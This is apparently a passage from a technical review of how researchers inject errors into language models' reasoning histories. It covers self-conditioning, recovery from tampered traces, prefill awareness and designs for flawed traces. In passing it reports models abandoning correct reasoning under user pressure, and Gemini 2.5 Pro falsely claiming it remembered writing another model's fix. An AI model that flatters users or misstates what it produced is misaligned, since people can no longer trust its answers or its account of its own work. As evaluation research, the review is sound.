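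Garcia's study is also narrow. All the models are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the problems are arithmetic, though Qwen 2.5-3B also followed wrong answers on 76% of 150 common-sense questions. The main results apply only to reasoning that ends with an explicit answer line. The model always answers the same question that the solution addresses, whereas in the running sum it has to use the old answer as an input to a new one, so the percentages may not carry over.

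### Thinking models

In an earlier experiment, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025, *Process or Result?*) tested the thinking models DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao. They took correct reasoning by R1 and changed digits in the results at the end of its calculations, leaving the steps alone. They then gave each model the question, followed by "Below is your previous thought" and the altered reasoning. For every model except R1, the "previous thought" was another model's.

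In one case, R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The researchers had changed one digit of the product in the trace it was given, so the trace contradicted itself. R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the last addition with correct partial sums. It then wrote down the altered product, which was exactly one million too high, so its new trace was also contradictory.

Cui and colleagues report a "compromising rate" of D / (2D − C), where D is the number of digits they changed and C is the number of those changes the model adopted. A model that adopts none of the changes scores 0.5, and one that adopts all of them scores 1. On word problems with one changed digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. So the first three always adopted the wrong digit, o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did.

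There were only six word problems, and R1 gave no final answer on three of them, so its perfect score rests on the other three. In the separate arithmetic test, models added and multiplied very large numbers. They were more likely to notice the error when more digits had changed, probably because the result was further off. Small and large errors can therefore give quite different results, even if each counts as one wrong answer.

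R1's reasoning time also fell sharply after tampering, in some cases by more than 60%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to misplaced confidence in the supplied result, but they compared runs given altered reasoning with runs given no earlier reasoning. A model that receives a complete solution may think less whether or not the solution contains an error. Their results give a reason to suspect this, because R1 could also stop without answering when they sent back its reasoning unaltered. A control condition that supplied the original reasoning would have separated the effect of the error from the effect of having a solution to read.

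*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used far more questions, with 198 difficult science questions from GPQA and 88 questions about global facts from MMLU. The researchers added an unsupported conclusion to the end of a finished thinking block, similar to "But after considering all this, the correct answer is...". The model then either had to answer at once or could explain itself first.

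| Model | Science, at once | Science, after explaining | Facts, at once | Facts, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77% | 23% | 98% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 17% | 71% | 74% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24% | 15% | 37% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 17% | 13% | 10% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that matched the added conclusion. Letting the models explain made three of these four much less likely to follow it on the science questions. The three 32B models are all built on Qwen 2.5-32B, yet they range from 10% to 74% on the factual questions. Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill-32B with additional reinforcement learning, so the difference between those two points to training rather than size. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong line only 1% of the time in Garcia's test, but the experiments aren't fully comparable, because the original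 reasoning here was not always correct and the added sentence sounds like a change of mind.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show more clearly why the chance to explain matters. They gave smaller models progressively longer parts of a stronger model's reasoning. On competition mathematics (AIME), when the smaller models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the supplied text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The immediate answers were mostly copied, while further reasoning let the models build on the supplied steps. This pattern did not hold on a broad set of knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro), where 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the text contained the answer, probably because the models already knew some of them.

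Letting the model reason in the running sum therefore tests something different from requiring only the total. The written reasoning also helps with scoring, because if the new trace begins with "the previous total is 61", the evaluator knows where a reply of −35 came from.

### Newer models and natural contradictions

The closest evidence for a 2026 model is in *Pigeonholing*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports that wrong answers in the context lowered performance by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding. For mathematics problems that a model always solved on its own, the wrong answer was a random whole number from 0 to 100, so the errors did not have to be plausible to lower performance.

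But these wrong answers came without any correct reasoning. The result shows that a wrong answer alone can mislead fairly recent commercial models. It doesn't show whether a correct derivation next to the answer would have prevented this. Evaluators can't edit the thinking block in current Claude models, but they could test this by writing the correct steps and the wrong total into an earlier visible reply.

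Such histories also occur without injected errors. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes thinking models that reach the correct conclusion in their reasoning but give a wrong answer under pressure from the user. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the model's most probable answer immediately after the reasoning. A later turn may have to build on such a contradiction, so how a model handles it is worth measuring in its own right.

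Contradictions can also get into a history even when the evaluator tries to avoid them. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) had models write reasoning that led to a given wrong answer. In one example, a model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach the required 36. Such a trace ends with the intended answer but still contains the correct one.

### What an answer-only edit can measure

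An answer-only edit can measure how often a model builds on the stated answer instead of the reasoning. Call this share f. If the edit is meant to measure execution as well, f has a direct effect on the score. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability q, whatever the history contains, and the last answer in the history is wrong with probability r. If the evaluator accepts only replies that build on the stated answer, expected accuracy is

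q × [1 − r(1 − f)].

If the evaluator accepts only replies that build on the trace, it is

q × (1 − rf).

In both cases accuracy usually falls as r rises, even though the model is assumed not to self-condition. If execution is perfect, r is 50% and f is 1%, as it is for Qwen 2.5-32B, accuracy is 50.5% under the first rule and 99.5% under the second.

This artificial decline disappears if the evaluator accepts both −35 and −39 and counts any other number as a new mistake. The objection from Sinha and colleagues remains, because the contradiction itself could still cause new mistakes. An evaluator can estimate that effect by adding histories with correct answers but wrong traces, and histories in which a wrong answer follows from a wrong trace. This resembles Garcia's four combinations, but Garcia does not describe matching the wrong answers to the corrupted steps, so even the combination with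 two errors may have been contradictory.

Some non-thinking models of about 7 billion parameters, such as Mistral-7B, nearly always follow the last line. For these models, an answer-only edit works much like an error in a history of bare answers, with the advantage that the traces remain, so the model keeps reasoning. The edit has almost no effect on Qwen 2.5-32B, so a flat accuracy curve would mean only that the error never entered the calculation. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B fall in between, so their scores would mix the two behaviours.

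For thinking models, f depends heavily on the task, the training and the chance to reason, so it isn't safe to reuse a figure from another experiment. The evaluator needs to measure f on the actual task first, which takes only a short pilot with one altered answer per conversation.

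## When the model doubts or disowns its history

The formulas for answer-only edits assumed that a model carries out each step equally well whatever its history contains. Sinha and colleagues doubted this, warning that a model whose past conclusions contradict its past reasoning "might learn to distrust its own reasoning". Here "learn" can only mean inference from the context, because the model's weights don't change during a test. Any distrust would therefore last only as long as the contradictory text stays in the context. The warning is half a sentence in an appendix, and they did not test it.

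### Four responses to a bad history

In the history where the trace derives 57 but the stated total is 61, the model may notice the mismatch, use 57, and keep trusting the rest, which is error detection. It may instead trust the whole history less, including correct traces from other turns, as Sinha and colleagues feared. It may judge that it did not write the text. Or it may ignore every earlier total and add up the dictionary values again.

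These responses can occur separately or together. Recomputing is an action, while the other three are judgements that may or may not lead to it. A thinking model might recompute in every turn out of habit, without suspecting anything. After *doubt* and *cable*, the reply −39 is compatible with all four, so we can't tell from the number alone which of them occurred.

### How distrust can hide self-conditioning

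If a model imitates the errors in its history, its accuracy falls as the error rate rises. If the errors also make it suspicious enough to recompute, its accuracy may rise, because it no longer depends on the faulty totals and may also work more carefully. Let c be the model's accuracy when it builds on the history, a its accuracy when it recomputes, and d the share of turns in which it recomputes. Overall accuracy is then

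(1 − d) × c + d × a.

The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that a is always 95% and that the evaluator accepts any total that follows correctly from either the stated total or the true one.

| Wrong answers in the history | Accuracy when building on it (c) | Share of turns recomputed (d) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 90% |
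| 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% |

The model self-conditions strongly, but its distrust of the history offsets the effect, so the overall curve is perfectly flat. An evaluator who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that errors in the history have no effect.

The scoring rule also affects the results. Read literally, turn accuracy counts the true total as wrong when it follows a wrong total. Under that reading, the same hypothetical model would score 90%, 78%, 58% and 37%, which looks like a collapse.

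Distrusting its history helps a model only if it can recompute the answers. Models that answer without reasoning cannot do this at turn 100, so distrust is unlikely to have made the decline that Sinha and colleagues measured in them much smaller. The confound is more serious for thinking models, whose curve could be flat because distrust offset the harm from the errors. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen3 models may have ignored their earlier answers at every error rate, including zero. In that case, the errors did not cause the recomputing, and no distrust was involved.

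### Errors and noise in three older models

The closest thing to a test of general distrust is an experiment on now-obsolete models. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B recover from wrong numbers in their own reasoning. For each model and each of four sets of arithmetic word problems, they sampled 300 traces that reached the right answer and checked by hand that the reasoning was valid. They then changed a number the answer depended on, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

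Three annotators read the results and sorted the recoveries into two groups, which the paper calls faithful and unfaithful. According to the main text, a recovery is faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error. The annotation rules in the appendix are looser and also count replies in which the model redid the calculation or wrote the right number after the wrong one without comment. "Visible" and "silent" are better names, because "faithful" already has other meanings. In a silent recovery, the model reaches the right answer, but nothing intelligible in the text explains how it got past the error.

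In one experiment, the researchers made the number too high by either 1 or 101. In another, they changed it by at most 3 in either direction and also replaced ten random characters, none of them digits, in the text before the error. The noise leaves the arithmetic alone. It only suggests that the text is unreliable, so it should increase general distrust without making the wrong number itself easier to spot. The results for GSM8K are typical, with visible recoveries in brackets, as a share of all replies:

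| Model | Error of 1 | Error of 101 | Error of up to 3 | Error of up to 3, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% (51%) | 98% (81%) | 79% (52%) | 83% (69%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% (3%) | 90% (2%) | 70% (3%) | 99% (1%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% (3%) | 79% (7%) | 42% (1%) | 52% (1%) |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, as expected if they detect implausible numbers. The noise also helped all three. With ten garbled characters, Claude 3 Opus almost never mentioned the error, yet it recovered from small errors in 98% to 100% of cases on all four problem sets, compared with 83% to 97% for errors of 101 without noise.

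This fits the idea that signs of carelessness make a model rely less on its history. But every noisy trace also contained a wrong number, so the experiment can't show whether noise makes a model reject correct steps too. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the model distrusts its history or just checks it more closely. The garbled text may also have been harder to build on.

When Yee and colleagues instead explicitly told the models to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, Claude 3 Opus recovered in 77% of GSM8K cases. That was much less often than with noise, but 16% of its replies were now visible recoveries. Llama 3's overall recovery rate did not change detectably.

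They concluded that visible and silent recovery have separate mechanisms, and said that whatever increased one decreased the other. Their figures contradict the second claim, because the larger error increased both kinds of recovery in Llama 3. The evidence shows that counting only visible corrections would greatly underestimate how often some models recover. By that count, Claude 3 Opus would seem to miss nearly every error it recovered from.

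### Repeated errors

With GPT-4 alone, the researchers also varied where the error occurred:

- A copying error changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or the trace. In one problem, a farm produces 5 tons of grapes per acre, and the altered trace gives 7.
- A calculation error changes a number where the trace first derives it.
- A propagated error changes a derived number in two places, so that the later text appears to confirm it.

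Depending on the problem set, GPT-4 recovered from between 95% and 99% of copying errors and between 74% and 79% of calculation errors, but only between 26% and 54% of propagated errors. When the error appeared twice, silent recoveries rose and visible ones fell sharply on two of the four sets. On SVAMP, for example, visible recoveries fell from 55% to 14% and silent ones rose from 21% to 41%.

In the running sum, a misread dictionary value is a copying error, and a wrong total that later turns carry forward is a propagated error. The model is much more likely to notice injected wrong totals when they are isolated than when each error carries through to later turns, even if the reported error rate is the same.

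Two of the sample replies have problems that a final score wouldn't show. In one, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered trace gives Samantha $123 instead of $125, which leaves Daisy with $173. GPT-4 then added $100, $125 and $173. It had corrected Samantha's amount without saying so but kept Daisy's, so the final answer was still wrong and the correction didn't count as a recovery.

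In the other, the trace divides 60 yogurts into sets of four, and the researchers changed the result from 15 to 16. They cut the text immediately after the number, which let GPT-4 continue it as "16.5", so the error in the final trace was no longer the one they had injected. Cutting the text after the unit or at the end of the sentence would have prevented this.

### Noticing an error without escaping it

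A model that has noticed an error can still follow it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models an incorrect draft solution and told them to verify it before solving the problem again. It used problems that strong open-weight models solve only some of the time. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models scored roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower than they did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B fell much further, from 52% to 18% on ten problems from the 2024 AIME. The strongest commercial models lost little. On the same problems, GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

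Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without it, even with this label.

Cheng and colleagues then looked only at replies in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these replies, two Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, and sometimes better, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. They point out that selecting these replies favours good performance, so the Nemotron result may partly reflect easier cases. The selection also makes the GPT-OSS-20B result more convincing, because the model's accuracy was low even in a favourable sample.

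The results suggest that both forces in the invented table exist and that their balance varies by model. Some of the tested models had written the drafts, but the prompt did not present them as the model's own earlier output, so the experiment does not show how a model treats errors it takes for its own. Even so, an evaluator who takes a remark such as "this step is wrong" as proof of recovery would overestimate recovery, at least for models like GPT-OSS-20B.

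### Can a model tell that its trace has changed?

Error injection is meant to study how a model behaves when it believes it made the mistakes in its history. A model that disowns that history may behave differently. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight thinking models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They modified half of the traces and asked the models which ones had changed, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

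Without a warning that traces might have been modified, the models were no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and the difference was often not significant. On the science questions and the broad knowledge questions, most results were indistinguishable from guessing even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace.

The models were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models recognize abnormal reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own style. When told that a step had changed and asked which one, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 43% to 90% of the knowledge questions, but a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few per cent.

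None of these edits was a deliberate reasoning error, so the results don't show how often a wrong calculation would arouse suspicion. It may do so more often than these edits did. Napa and colleagues cite informal experiments by Bartosz Cywiński and others, in which models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice those that affected a decision or contradicted an instruction.

### Prefill awareness

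Claude models have done better at this task. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone inserted or edited. A model might reject errors or harmful content no matter who wrote them, so they tested for this ability with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those on which the model chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

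The researchers then inserted text favouring the other option in one of three places: the beginning of a thinking block, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier turn followed by the user asking for a final choice. In the main comparison, the tested model had itself written this "foreign" text on instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 did not allow prefilled thinking, so the researchers opened an imitation thinking block in its visible reply.

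They measured two things. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that some of its earlier text was inserted. Resistance means that it returns to its usual preference, whether or not it says anything about the insertion. Claude Opus 4.5 gave these results, as shares of all trials:

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
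| Beginning of thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Beginning of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never flagged untampered text as inserted (a 0% false-positive rate), but it missed most insertions. Across all eight models, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was only 0.08. A model can recognize inserted text and follow it anyway, or reject it without questioning where it came from.

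Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Rewriting the text in another model's style multiplied Claude Opus 4.5's odds of detection by 4.7 but had little consistent effect on resistance. When the text argued against the model's usual preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high, while the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high.

On a separate set of questions about ethics and AI safety, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted thinking in 87% of cases, but its ability to detect the insertion was close to chance. It typically blamed the question or called the inserted answer its own mistake. A model can therefore reject the content of its history while still accepting that it wrote it.

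The inserted earlier turn is the most relevant condition for the running sum, and the only one of the three that current Claude models still permit. A bare total has hardly any recognizable style, but a full reasoning trace has much more, so adding reasoning to the history gives the model a new reason to disown it. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by having the tested model write the inserted text in imitation of five of its own normal replies. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate then fell to 6% for thinking and 0% for the other two conditions.

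### What stronger prompting reveals

The 9% to 35% figures are low estimates, because the model had to reply immediately with "me" or "not me". Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of tampered conversations that the model flags and the share of untampered ones that it accepts. In a comparison of prompts, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before replying raised its balanced accuracy for inserted thinking from 72% to 96%. For inserted earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose from close to 50% to about 70%, either with reasoning or with a detailed description of how prefilling works. It fell when the question did not mention insertion.

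When the model detected an inserted turn, it cited an unfamiliar voice in 69% of cases and a contradiction in 50%, usually between the earlier answer and its new one. A wrong total that conflicts with the trace above it might provide similar evidence of tampering. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. For inserted thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always pointed to the unusual visible thinking tag, although the published examples of untampered replies contain the same tag.

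Warning the model before it answered had a broader effect. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance rate by 17 to 45. When the earlier turn was genuine, the model wrongly backed away from it 12% of the time, up from 1%. Error detection can't explain that increase, because nothing was wrong with those turns. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a model can come to trust its history less in general, though the model had been explicitly warned and the conversations were about preferences, not calculations.

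Models almost never raise the issue without such a prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in 198 conversations and tested 14 models. Every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases when simply asked to continue the conversation. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, it rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't take silence as evidence that the model accepts the history as its own.

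### Misleading signs of self-recognition

A model's denial that it wrote something can also have little to do with who wrote it. Wang and colleagues showed models complete records of attempts to fix real software bugs and asked whether they had written them. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied, "I remember the whole thinking process," when shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

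This success bias is a particular problem for error injection, because a history with more errors looks less successful. A model could disown such a history more often for that reason alone, even if every error were its own. A rising share of "not me" replies would then look as if the model were noticing the inserted errors more often.

Hidden formatting caused another false signal. The researchers ran their tests in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which could add an encoded message identifier to the end of the model's turns when it reloaded saved conversations with GPT-5.2. The tested model received this identifier, but the conversation viewer did not show it. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these identifiers as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by about 8 points in the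 opposite direction on the software records. Evaluators can catch such artefacts only by reading the raw request that their software sends.

In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of histories in which an AI agent had seriously misbehaved. This detection figure also needs caution, because the researchers had no genuine examples of the model behaving that way and so could not measure how often it would disown its own misconduct.

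### Separating distrust from error detection

A model that only detects an error would probably treat just the faulty step and whatever depends on it differently, while a model that distrusts its history would probably also doubt parts that contain no error, or catch later errors it would otherwise have accepted. An evaluator could test this by giving two long running-sum conversations the same last two turns, in which the final trace misreads a value, so both the trace and the answer give 67 instead of 57. The earlier turns would all be correct in one conversation, while in the other several of the earlier answers would contradict their traces.

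The user then names *doubt* and *cable*. A model that builds on the last turn replies −29, and one that recomputes replies −39. The last turn is identical in both conversations, so the model has the same direct evidence in each that 67 is wrong. If it replies −39 more often after the contradictory turns, those turns probably reduced its reliance on the history. Any other number counts as a new mistake, so imitation of the earlier errors is counted separately. A third conversation, in which earlier wrong answers follow from wrong traces, would show whether contradictions have more effect than errors alone.

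Another test is a history with noise but no error. If the noise makes the model recompute correct totals, it has lowered the model's trust in the history generally. The evaluator would have to look for this in the model's reasoning, because the answer is the same whether the model recomputes a correct total or copies it.

The evaluator can ask the model whether it wrote the history, using a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't influence the next total. Because of the success bias, the comparison should include errors that the model really made. Presenting the same error as the user's work would show whether it matters who appears to have made it.

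None of these studies made the decisive comparison for errors in reasoning. Yee and colleagues used noise and wrong numbers but did not include a noisy trace that was free of errors. Wang and colleagues included untampered controls but studied preferences, and Napa and colleagues made edits that were not calculation errors.

A simpler check would help explain the flat Qwen3 curve. Sinha and colleagues report that the models' thinking did not refer to earlier answers, but don't break this down by error rate. The models are open-weight, so anyone can rerun them and count how often the thinking starts from the last stated total or adds up all the words again at each error rate. If recomputing becomes more common as the error rate rises, the errors are changing how the model uses its history, and the flat curve may hide self-conditioning. If recomputing is equally common with a fully correct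 history, distrust is not needed to explain the curve.

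## Writing whole flawed traces by program or with another model

An evaluator can avoid a contradictory history by making the reasoning wrong too, so that the wrong answer follows from a wrong step. A short program can write such traces for the running sum because it can calculate every line. When no program can calculate a task's steps, another model has to write the mistake, and someone has to check the result.

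### A program for the running sum

With two words per turn, a trace has four steps: two lookups in the dictionary and two additions. The program corrupts one of them.

1. Write all four steps correctly, starting from the previous total.
2. Pick one step at random and replace its result with a wrong number.
3. Recompute every later step from that number, and give the last result as the answer.
4. Confirm that every other step is correct for the numbers it uses, and that the answer has changed.

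In turn one the previous total is 0. If the program picks the lookup of *alarm* and changes 88 to 98, the additions become 0 + 98 = 98 and 98 − 31 = 67, so the answer is 67. The trace contains one mistake, and its answer follows from its steps.

Because the task only adds, an error of 10 in any step makes the total wrong by 10. The program can therefore reach 67 by four routes:

| Step with the error | *alarm* | *coach* | First addition | Second addition |
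|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup | 98 | −31 | 0 + 98 = 98 | 98 − 31 = 67 |
| Second lookup | 88 | −21 | 0 + 88 = 88 | 88 − 21 = 67 |
| First addition | 88 | −31 | 0 + 88 = 98 | 98 − 31 = 67 |
| Second addition | 88 | −31 | 0 + 88 = 88 | 88 − 31 = 67 |

This lets an evaluator compare different kinds of mistakes that lead to the same wrong answer. Some are less believable than others, though, because hardly any model would write 0 + 88 = 98.

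Misread words cause a further problem when they come up again. In the main experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which draws one word per turn at random from 100, about 36 of the first 99 lookups repeat an earlier word. Suppose turn 1 misreads *alarm* as 98 and the word returns at turn 40. If turn 40 gives the correct value, 88, the history is inconsistent. If it gives 98 again, the history contains two errors instead of one. At turn 100, the model could also copy the 98 from an old trace instead of consulting the dictionary, which would repeat an old error rather than make a new one. The turn under test should therefore use only words that the history has never misread.

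### Carrying the wrong total forward

If the program starts turn two from the wrong total, 67, the trace runs 67 − 64 = 3, then 3 − 32 = −29. If it starts from the true total, 57, the trace runs 57 − 64 = −7, then −7 − 32 = −39.

Starting from the true total brings back the contradiction the method is supposed to remove, this time between two turns. It also gives the model an example of dropping the last stated total without comment, which it may imitate. The program could add a line such as "the previous total should have been 57", but then the history would contain an example of self-correction, and a model that recovers may just be copying it.

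Carrying the error forward keeps the history consistent and fits turn accuracy. But one early error makes every later total wrong, so the evaluator can't control the share of wrong answers and should set the share of bad updates instead. The program must also check for errors that cancel, because a later error of −10 would offset an earlier +10 and make the totals correct again.

Having later steps inherit the error is the better default for the running sum, but not for every task. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* points out that researchers established self-conditioning on histories from tasks without an environment. If an agent misreads a bank balance and checks it again in the next turn, the bank returns the true figure, so a realistic history would return to the true value.

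### One error rate, many treatments

Ten turns with two words each contain 40 steps. There are 658,008 ways to choose which 5 of those steps contain errors. If each wrong result can be off by 1 or 10 in either direction, each choice has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, for a total of about 674 million histories.

All of these histories have the same error rate per step, 5 in 40 or 12.5%, but differ by other measures. The errors may fall in as few as two turns or as many as five, so 20% to 50% of turns contain at least one. If wrong totals carry forward and no errors cancel, the share of wrong answers ranges from 20%, when all the errors are in the last two turns, to 100%, when one is in the first.

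The measured effect also depends on the mixture of errors. If a share wₖ of the errors is of kind k, and errors of that kind lower later accuracy by Eₖ, the average drop is roughly

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …

Suppose lookup errors cause a drop of 2 percentage points and addition errors cause a drop of 20. An evaluator whose program injects both equally often would measure a drop of 11 points, while one whose program injects 90% lookup errors would measure 3.8. The two evaluators could then disagree about how strongly a model self-conditions only because they chose different mixtures of errors.

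These numbers are invented, but the kind and position of an error do matter in other settings. GPT-4 recovered from copying errors more often than from calculation errors in experiments by Yee and colleagues. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports that errors near the end of a chain lowered its rated quality more than errors near the start. Inserting irrelevant steps, or steps from another question's reasoning, lowered the rating by 27% to 51%. The ratings measure how good the reasoning looked, not what a model did after reading it, so they are only indirect evidence about self-conditioning.

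### Is the problem intractable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that a controlled experiment would have to manage the type, frequency and location of the errors systematically, "making the setup intractable". That is true if the experiment must test every pattern of errors, but an evaluator who wants averages doesn't need to test them all.

The precision of an average depends on sample size and hardly at all on how many patterns exist. If an evaluator draws 1,000 histories at random and runs the model once on each, the 95% margin of error for accuracy is at most about 3 percentage points, however many patterns there are.

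A factorial design can also show which features matter. The evaluator could give each history one of two settings on five features:

- lookup errors or addition errors
- one error or five
- errors in the first half or the second half
- results off by 1 or by 10
- wrong totals carried forward or reset

This makes 32 combinations. With 100 histories for each, the experiment takes 3,200 requests, plus some for an error-free baseline. Every history contributes to all five comparisons, so each comparison has 1,600 runs on each side and a margin of at most about 3.5 points. The margin is wider, about 7 points, for testing whether two features interact, such as whether addition errors do more harm late in the history.

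*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses a simpler design of this sort to test whether a model that grades solutions reads the reasoning. It makes five versions of each of 720 solutions. One version changes only the final answer to a wrong number, and another puts that same wrong number everywhere the correct answer appears. Comparing the grader's judgments of these two versions shows whether it favors a wrong answer when the reasoning agrees with it.

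However, replacing a number everywhere does not recompute the steps. In the running sum, it would turn 88 − 31 = 57 into 88 − 31 = 67, so the error is always in the last addition. If another word also had the value 57, the replacement would corrupt that lookup too.

An average over sampled errors holds only for the mixture of errors that the evaluator chose, and more runs can't remove this limit. If the program picks steps uniformly, the error 0 + 88 = 98 counts as much as one that models really make. The problem seems laborious rather than intractable, though even broad coverage may not solve it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that a set covering the plausible errors was insufficient for teaching models to correct their own.

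### The trial with Gemma3

Sinha and colleagues first changed only the answers in histories with reasoning, and accuracy fell as the error rate rose. The altered answers no longer matched the traces, so they had a program write the traces too and tested Gemma3 models on these histories. Accuracy still fell, and they conclude that chain of thought does not fix self-conditioning.

This is evidence that contradictions between traces and answers didn't cause the whole decline. If they had, it should have disappeared when the program wrote both. The result also suggests that visible reasoning before each answer doesn't protect a model the way thinking seemed to protect Qwen3.

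The trial can't show which errors harmed performance. In their appendix, Sinha and colleagues distinguish lookup errors from addition errors but don't report separate results for them, where in the history they fell, or whether wrong totals carried forward. A steep decline could come from one kind of error alone. The result also covers only one family of non-thinking models from 2025, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis because they doubted the method.

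Text from a template may also read unlike anything Gemma3 would write. The template is presumably the same at every error rate, so it can't cause the decline by itself, but it could make the model more or less sensitive to errors. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having Gemma3 write correct traces and using a program to change only the numbers. Sinha and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could rerun the trial with the two kinds of error separated.

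### Asking another model for the mistake

In word problems, science questions or descriptions of images, a program usually can't work out what follows from a mistake, so evaluators ask a model to write the flawed text. The result depends on how they word the request.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to introduce exactly one subtle error that changes the final answer and to keep all other steps identical. These instructions conflict in the prompt's own example. Sara buys four apples for $8 and two oranges for $6, so she spends $14. In the flawed version the oranges cost $5, so the last line also has to change, to $8 + $5 = $13. A model that followed the instructions literally would leave $8 + $6 = $14 in the trace and give $13 as the answer, making the history contradictory. It would be clearer to ask the model to keep every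 step that doesn't depend on the error.

An evaluator can also prompt a model for only the faulty step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a prompt for a single next step that sounds plausible, is wrong, and resembles the earlier steps in style. If the tested model then continues from there, nobody has to recompute the later steps, but the error may not persist. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), only 27.8% of continuations carried an injected error through to a wrong answer. An evaluator who needs flawed histories would have to discard most runs, and the rest would overrepresent problems on which the model recovers badly.

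### Five classes of error in FACT-E

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, use flawed reasoning to grade sound reasoning. They cut a chain at some step, have a model write a flawed continuation, and ask whether the original continuation is better. A chain scores well if the model consistently prefers the original. The prompt for the flawed continuation names one of five classes of error, which would look like this in the running sum:

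| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation error | A particular operation or step | 88 + 31 = 119 |
| Conceptual swap | One concept replaces another | Uses the value of *cable* for *coach*: 88 − 32 = 56 |
| Misgeneralization | A specific idea becomes an invalid general rule | Treats every word beginning with *c* as −31 |
| Reordered logic | The order of the steps | Adds *coach* before *alarm*: −31 + 88 = 57 |
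| Contradiction | A statement conflicts with an earlier one | Gives *alarm* as 88, then adds 98 |

The classes are broad enough for many subjects, but two of them are poorly suited to error injection. Reordering the steps of a sum leaves the total correct, and a consistent flawed trace is meant to avoid contradictions.

The classes also overlap, as an example in the paper illustrates. In a right triangle DEF with its right angle at E, sin D is 0.7 and EF is 7. Both traces begin with the statement that DF is the hypotenuse. The original then calculates DF = 10 and uses Pythagoras' theorem to get DE = √51. The flawed one divides by DE instead of DF and stops at DE = 10. Sun and colleagues present this as an operation error, but it also swaps one side for another and contradicts the sentence before it.

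The flawed continuation is also shorter because it skips Pythagoras' theorem. Such differences are expected, since the model was prompted to write a "completely alternative reasoning chain" after the cut. If an evaluator put such text into a history, the error would come with changes in length, wording and the number of steps. Having a model write both continuations from the same opening does reduce differences in style, as the researchers intended.

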